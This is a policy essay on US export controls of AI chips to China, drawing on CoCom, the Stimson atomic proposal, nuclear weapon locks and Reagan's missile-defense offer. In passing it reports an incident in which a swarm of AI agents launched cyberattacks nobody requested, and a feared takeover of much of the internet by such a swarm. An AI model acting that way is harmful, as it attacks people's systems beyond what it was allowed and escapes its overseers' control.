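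The United States could put strong pressure on its allies. A 1951 law let it cut off aid to countries that shipped forbidden goods, and its troops protected most CoCom members. Even so, the allies followed the export lists only as long as they agreed with them. From 1952 CoCom had stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union, but Britain wanted to trade with China and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most of the other members followed. Enforcement was also uneven, as the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales showed.

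CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales.

How much allies matter depends on whether they make the same product or different parts of it. Suppose three countries make pipelaying machines, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing to sell. The buyer goes without only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is about 73 percent. With ten such countries, it falls to about 35 percent. Now suppose a product needs a part from each of three countries, and nobody else makes any of the parts. A single refusal would stop production. Even if each country independently has only a 50 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 88 percent.

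Advanced AI chips are closer to the product with three essential parts. TSMC makes 80 to 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to American Compass. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, and the third, Micron, is American. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and Japan's Tokyo Electron is a leading supplier of other equipment. China therefore cannot buy a chip as good as the H200 from any foreign seller outside the reach of American rules.

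South Korea may matter most in the short run, because memory limits Huawei's output. The American memory controls of December 2024 apply to Korean products too, and Samsung and SK Hynix have reason to comply because their factories in China depend on American equipment. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. It is the least likely of the four to depart from the American controls, because it relies on the United States for its defense.

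Chipmaking equipment is more like the pipelaying machines, because American, Japanese and Dutch companies compete in several types. American Compass complains that American toolmakers face tighter limits than allied ones, which still sell to China in large volumes. It wants Washington to get allies to join the controls if possible, and otherwise to use its jurisdiction over foreign products that contain American technology. To limit the dispute with allies, it suggests giving them a chance to adopt their own controls first and offering them help with critical minerals, since China could cut off their supply too.

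Such pressure can work as long as foreign machines need American parts, but it also gives ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to replace those parts. It is harder to justify now that Washington licenses H200 sales to China and collects a quarter of their value. If American officials ask a Dutch minister to give up ASML's Chinese sales, the minister can point out that the United States still allows Nvidia to sell there.

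## When sharing or restraint makes the holder safer

Asking China for concessions in exchange for chips makes sense only if a larger lead makes the United States safer. Some people think a lead can frighten a rival so much that the leader would be better off with a smaller one. If they are right, a state can have good reason to give up part of an advantage even when it gets nothing in return.

### The security dilemma

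A country that arms only to protect itself also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbor can't be sure what it intends and arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI computing are hard to tell apart, because a data center that finds software flaws in order to repair them can also find flaws to exploit.

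Timing adds a further danger, since a country that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. The weaker one has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost it 25. Fighting now is worth 40 − 25 = 15 to it. If it expects to keep 30 by waiting, it waits. If it expects the leader to leave it only 5, it fights. In general, it fights if

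pS − c > W

where S is the value of what they dispute, p is its chance of winning now, c is its cost of war and W is what it expects to have if it waits. Denying it technology can lower both p and W. A lower p makes war less attractive and a lower W makes it more attractive, so export controls could change the risk of war in either direction.

### Stimson's proposal on the atomic bomb

In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, wanted to protect the atomic lead. He advised President Truman to be slow to tell the Soviet Union anything, and to look for ways to use the lead to make Soviet society freer. By September he had decided that demanding a freer society would not work, because Moscow would resent it.

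Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, predicted that excluding the Soviets would start "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He thought they would have the bomb in four to 20 years, but the exact date mattered less to him than whether they would be cooperative by then. He therefore wanted to offer Moscow a deal directly, with British backing. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the Soviets and British did the same. It would also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments agreed not to use one without the others' consent. Stimson accepted that the approach might help the Soviets build a bomb "a little sooner".

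This offer was compatible with Sobolik's maxim because every American concession depended on a Soviet one. After the cabinet discussed the offer on 21 September, Robert Patterson supported it in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the administration was divided, and James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, held the opposite view.

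Truman never made the offer in that form. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international atomic authority at the United Nations, but it would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviets wanted a ban on the bombs first, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, just under four years after Stimson wrote.

Stimson was right that the monopoly would be short, but his offer probably would not have prevented the race, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program three weeks before the memorandum. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Washington did. Stimson also relied on the belief that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", which was a poor guide to Stalin. Still, the offer would have given away little, since Soviet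 spies had already obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

### Telling the Soviets about weapon locks

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called permissive action links, kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code. American officials wanted the Soviets to adopt the idea too, and the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described it in a public speech that December. Sharing it was in America's own interest, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without permission could have killed millions of Americans.

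In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied the American disclosure of nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union. He argues that the more complex a safety technology is, the harder it is for rivals to share. The early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could benefit from the general idea without seeing an American weapon. Engineers build more advanced locks deep into the weapon, so helping a rival with them means discussing how the weapons work. In the 1990s the United States turned down Chinese requests for help with locks. It later gave Pakistan other security equipment instead of locks. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon.

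The Soviet Union fitted locks to its nuclear weapons, but its secrecy makes it hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed. The locks had some military value, since a government that trusts them can spread its weapons among more units. Even so, the United States gave up almost nothing and reduced a danger to itself.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for shooting down ballistic missiles. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he offered the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a treaty under which both countries would eliminate their ballistic missiles and the United States would share the benefits of the defense.

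Gorbachev feared that a working shield would let the Americans strike first, according to the Nuclear Museum. Suppose the Soviets had 1,000 warheads and an American shield could stop 90 percent of incoming warheads. In a full Soviet attack, 100 would still get through. But if the Americans struck first and destroyed 900 warheads on the ground, only ten of the remaining 100 would reach the United States. The shield would be most useful to the side that struck first. If the Soviets had the same shield, it would stop most of an American first strike. Sharing could therefore have reduced the danger, but the Soviets had to believe that the Americans would share the shield in time.

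Gorbachev said he could not take Reagan's offer to share the missile shield seriously from a country that would not supply oil-drilling equipment or "even milk factories", according to the American notes in *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit. The talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand to confine the research to laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*. The two leaders signed a treaty on medium-range missiles in December 1987, after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to the defense program. The United States never built the shield Reagan had in mind, so nobody learned whether it would have shared one.

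Because Washington had refused minor exports for years, Moscow had no reason to expect it to keep its word when it wanted to make an exception for something important. The usual assessments of those refusals leave out this harm.

### What the distinction means for AI

A practical test for sharing a technology is whether the holder would still want the rival to have it during a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, Americans would have wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its weapons, but not more bombs.

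| What the United States could share | Effect on AI accidents in China | Effect on Chinese power |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of AI incidents | Warns developers about known dangers | Small |
| Tests for deceptive or uncontrolled behavior | Helps developers catch a dangerous model before they use it | Small |
| Ways to make models follow instructions reliably | Prevents some accidents | Considerable, since armies want reliable models too |
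| Protection of model weights against theft | Keeps dangerous models from criminals | Moderate, since it also keeps out American spies |
| AI chips | Depends on how the buyer uses them | Large |

Americans have a direct interest in preventing AI accidents in China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. A swarm that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou could do as much damage in the United States as one from San Francisco.

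Washington and Beijing have begun to share the safest items in the table. The White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China in September 2026. Before that month's talks on AI, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to discuss the risk of losing control of AI models and ways of moderating the speed of development.

Chips fail the test because the seller cannot confine them to safety work. A Chinese laboratory could use extra H200s to study how its models go wrong, but it could also use them to train a stronger model sooner. Anyone who defends a sale on safety grounds therefore has to make the separate argument that it calms Beijing.

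### Whether denying chips invites an attack

The argument that denial is dangerous starts from the belief that whichever side first builds AI with human-level general ability will win the contest. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* observes that many officials and analysts in Washington hold this belief. If Beijing holds it too, W in the formula above is close to zero for China, and any step that widens the American lead looks like a threat. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a March 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Chinese leaders could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent.

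Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor shows how denial can contribute to a war. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets, which in effect cut Japan off from the oil it depended on. The Japanese navy had fuel for perhaps two years, so it could still fight at full strength but would get weaker every month, and in December it attacked. The embargo was not solely to blame for the war, since American policy was a response to Japanese conquests. China could likewise use the chips it already has during a war after losing access to new ones. But China also makes chips, so its position would not deteriorate nearly as fast.

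Denying China AI chips also reduces what it would lose by invading Taiwan, because the TSMC factories that make them there would probably not survive. The United States would lose as much as before. This gives Beijing a reason to see the factories as a target, though it would also lose the ordinary chips it still buys from TSMC.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a policy on the threat of sabotage. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state close to dominating the others through AI, using insider tampering, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centers. They expect this threat to deter every state from trying. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

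Their scheme does not require selling China anything. It restricts chips by having governments license and track them, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. China also needs spies and hackers more than it needs an equal number of chips to deter an American bid for dominance. The scheme's main weakness is that nobody can see from outside when ordinary research turns into such a bid, so Beijing could strike too early at a harmless project or miss the real one.

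Selling chips would also do little to calm a government that feared permanent defeat. If all 879,000 licensed chips had reached China at the start of 2026, they would have brought it only about one to three and a half months closer to the American level of computing power. The harm from the sale would be small for the same reason.

Beijing's own conduct is better evidence, and it suggests that the chip controls have not brought China close to war. A government that was close to attacking because it lacked American chips would be unlikely to leave hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong warehouses. Chinese leaders may still fear the finished AI systems.

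### China's official objections

The Chinese government says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi Jinping presented in October 2023, opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and objects to disrupting the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Officials accuse Washington of stretching national security to cover ordinary trade and of defending its technological hegemony. In December 2022 China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization against the US chip controls. The United States replied that it alone can judge its national security.

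Amodei's September essay, which urged the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, revived the dispute. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay as a Cold War script, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). An expert quoted in the state-media article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) called Amodei's statements "hostile" and "groundless".

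The charge of commercial interest has some basis, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys the same scarce computing power they want. But Anthropic could benefit from a policy and still be right to support it. Beijing's appeal to open trade is hard to reconcile with its own export controls on rare earths and its restrictions on buying Nvidia chips. Its complaint of containment is more consistent, and either side of a security dilemma could be expected to make it.

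Some Chinese engineers describe their work as a way to avoid ceding advantage to a rival. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his skills within a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same models anyway, and because he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is one engineer and does not speak for the government, but AI developers in San Francisco would recognize his reasoning.

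### A lead as time for caution

Amodei wants to keep chips from China so that American companies can slow down. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make their models safer. According to Bauschard, he also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

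His company was arguing for the controls before he began arguing for slowing down. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

The lead alone is too short for what Amodei wants. If American companies are seven and a half months ahead, the middle of the range Dan Wang gave in November, and then halve their pace, the time they gain depends on how fast China continues to advance.

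| China's pace, compared with before | Time until China catches up | Delay in American AI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 25 months | 12.5 months |
| 65% | 50 months | 25 months |
| 50% or less | Never | No limit |

If China does not slow down, the Americans gain exactly the length of their lead. Gaining Amodei's year or two would require China to slow by about a fifth to a third as well. Tighter chip controls might cause part of that slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. The calculation depends heavily on the size of this effect, which nobody has measured.

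A brief slowdown requires fewer assumptions. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that the United States could slow down for a month without much risk to its lead. A reply to his forum post compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, with an American model that had passed its benchmark score exactly six months earlier.

A lead gives American companies time, but it doesn't make them use it for safety. Because they also compete with one another, a company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. Amodei therefore wants legislation that would apply to all of them. In November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. According to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

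### What each policy assumes about China

Jervis pointed out that the right policy depends on why the rival is arming. A concession can calm a frightened rival, but it encourages an ambitious one to ask for more. Each policy under discussion depends on a guess about which kind of rival China is.

| American policy | What China has to do for it to work |
|---|---|
| Refuse chips and seek the largest lead | Accept falling further behind without sabotage or war |
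| Refuse chips and use the lead to slow down | Progress slowly enough that it does not overtake |
| Sell chips to reassure Beijing | Feel safer, and not gain much military strength from them |
| Offer chips in return for limits on AI development | Let outsiders check its compliance, and value the chips enough to keep the agreement |

China seems unlikely to accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that it will reject any such deal, and that Washington should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get one that limits both countries. Stimson would have objected that negotiating with a weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" makes the other side more suspicious. But his alternative of trusting Stalin first would have been a gamble, and Beijing would have something to gain if Washington offered to lift the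 threat in exchange for a mutual deal.

Inspection would be the hardest part, since satellite images don't show what a data center is computing. Inspectors would need access to the chips' activity logs, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Until the two countries agree on how to inspect, the United States could offer limited chip access in stages and stop if China refused checks. The United States would have less to offer if China had already bought most of the chips it wanted.
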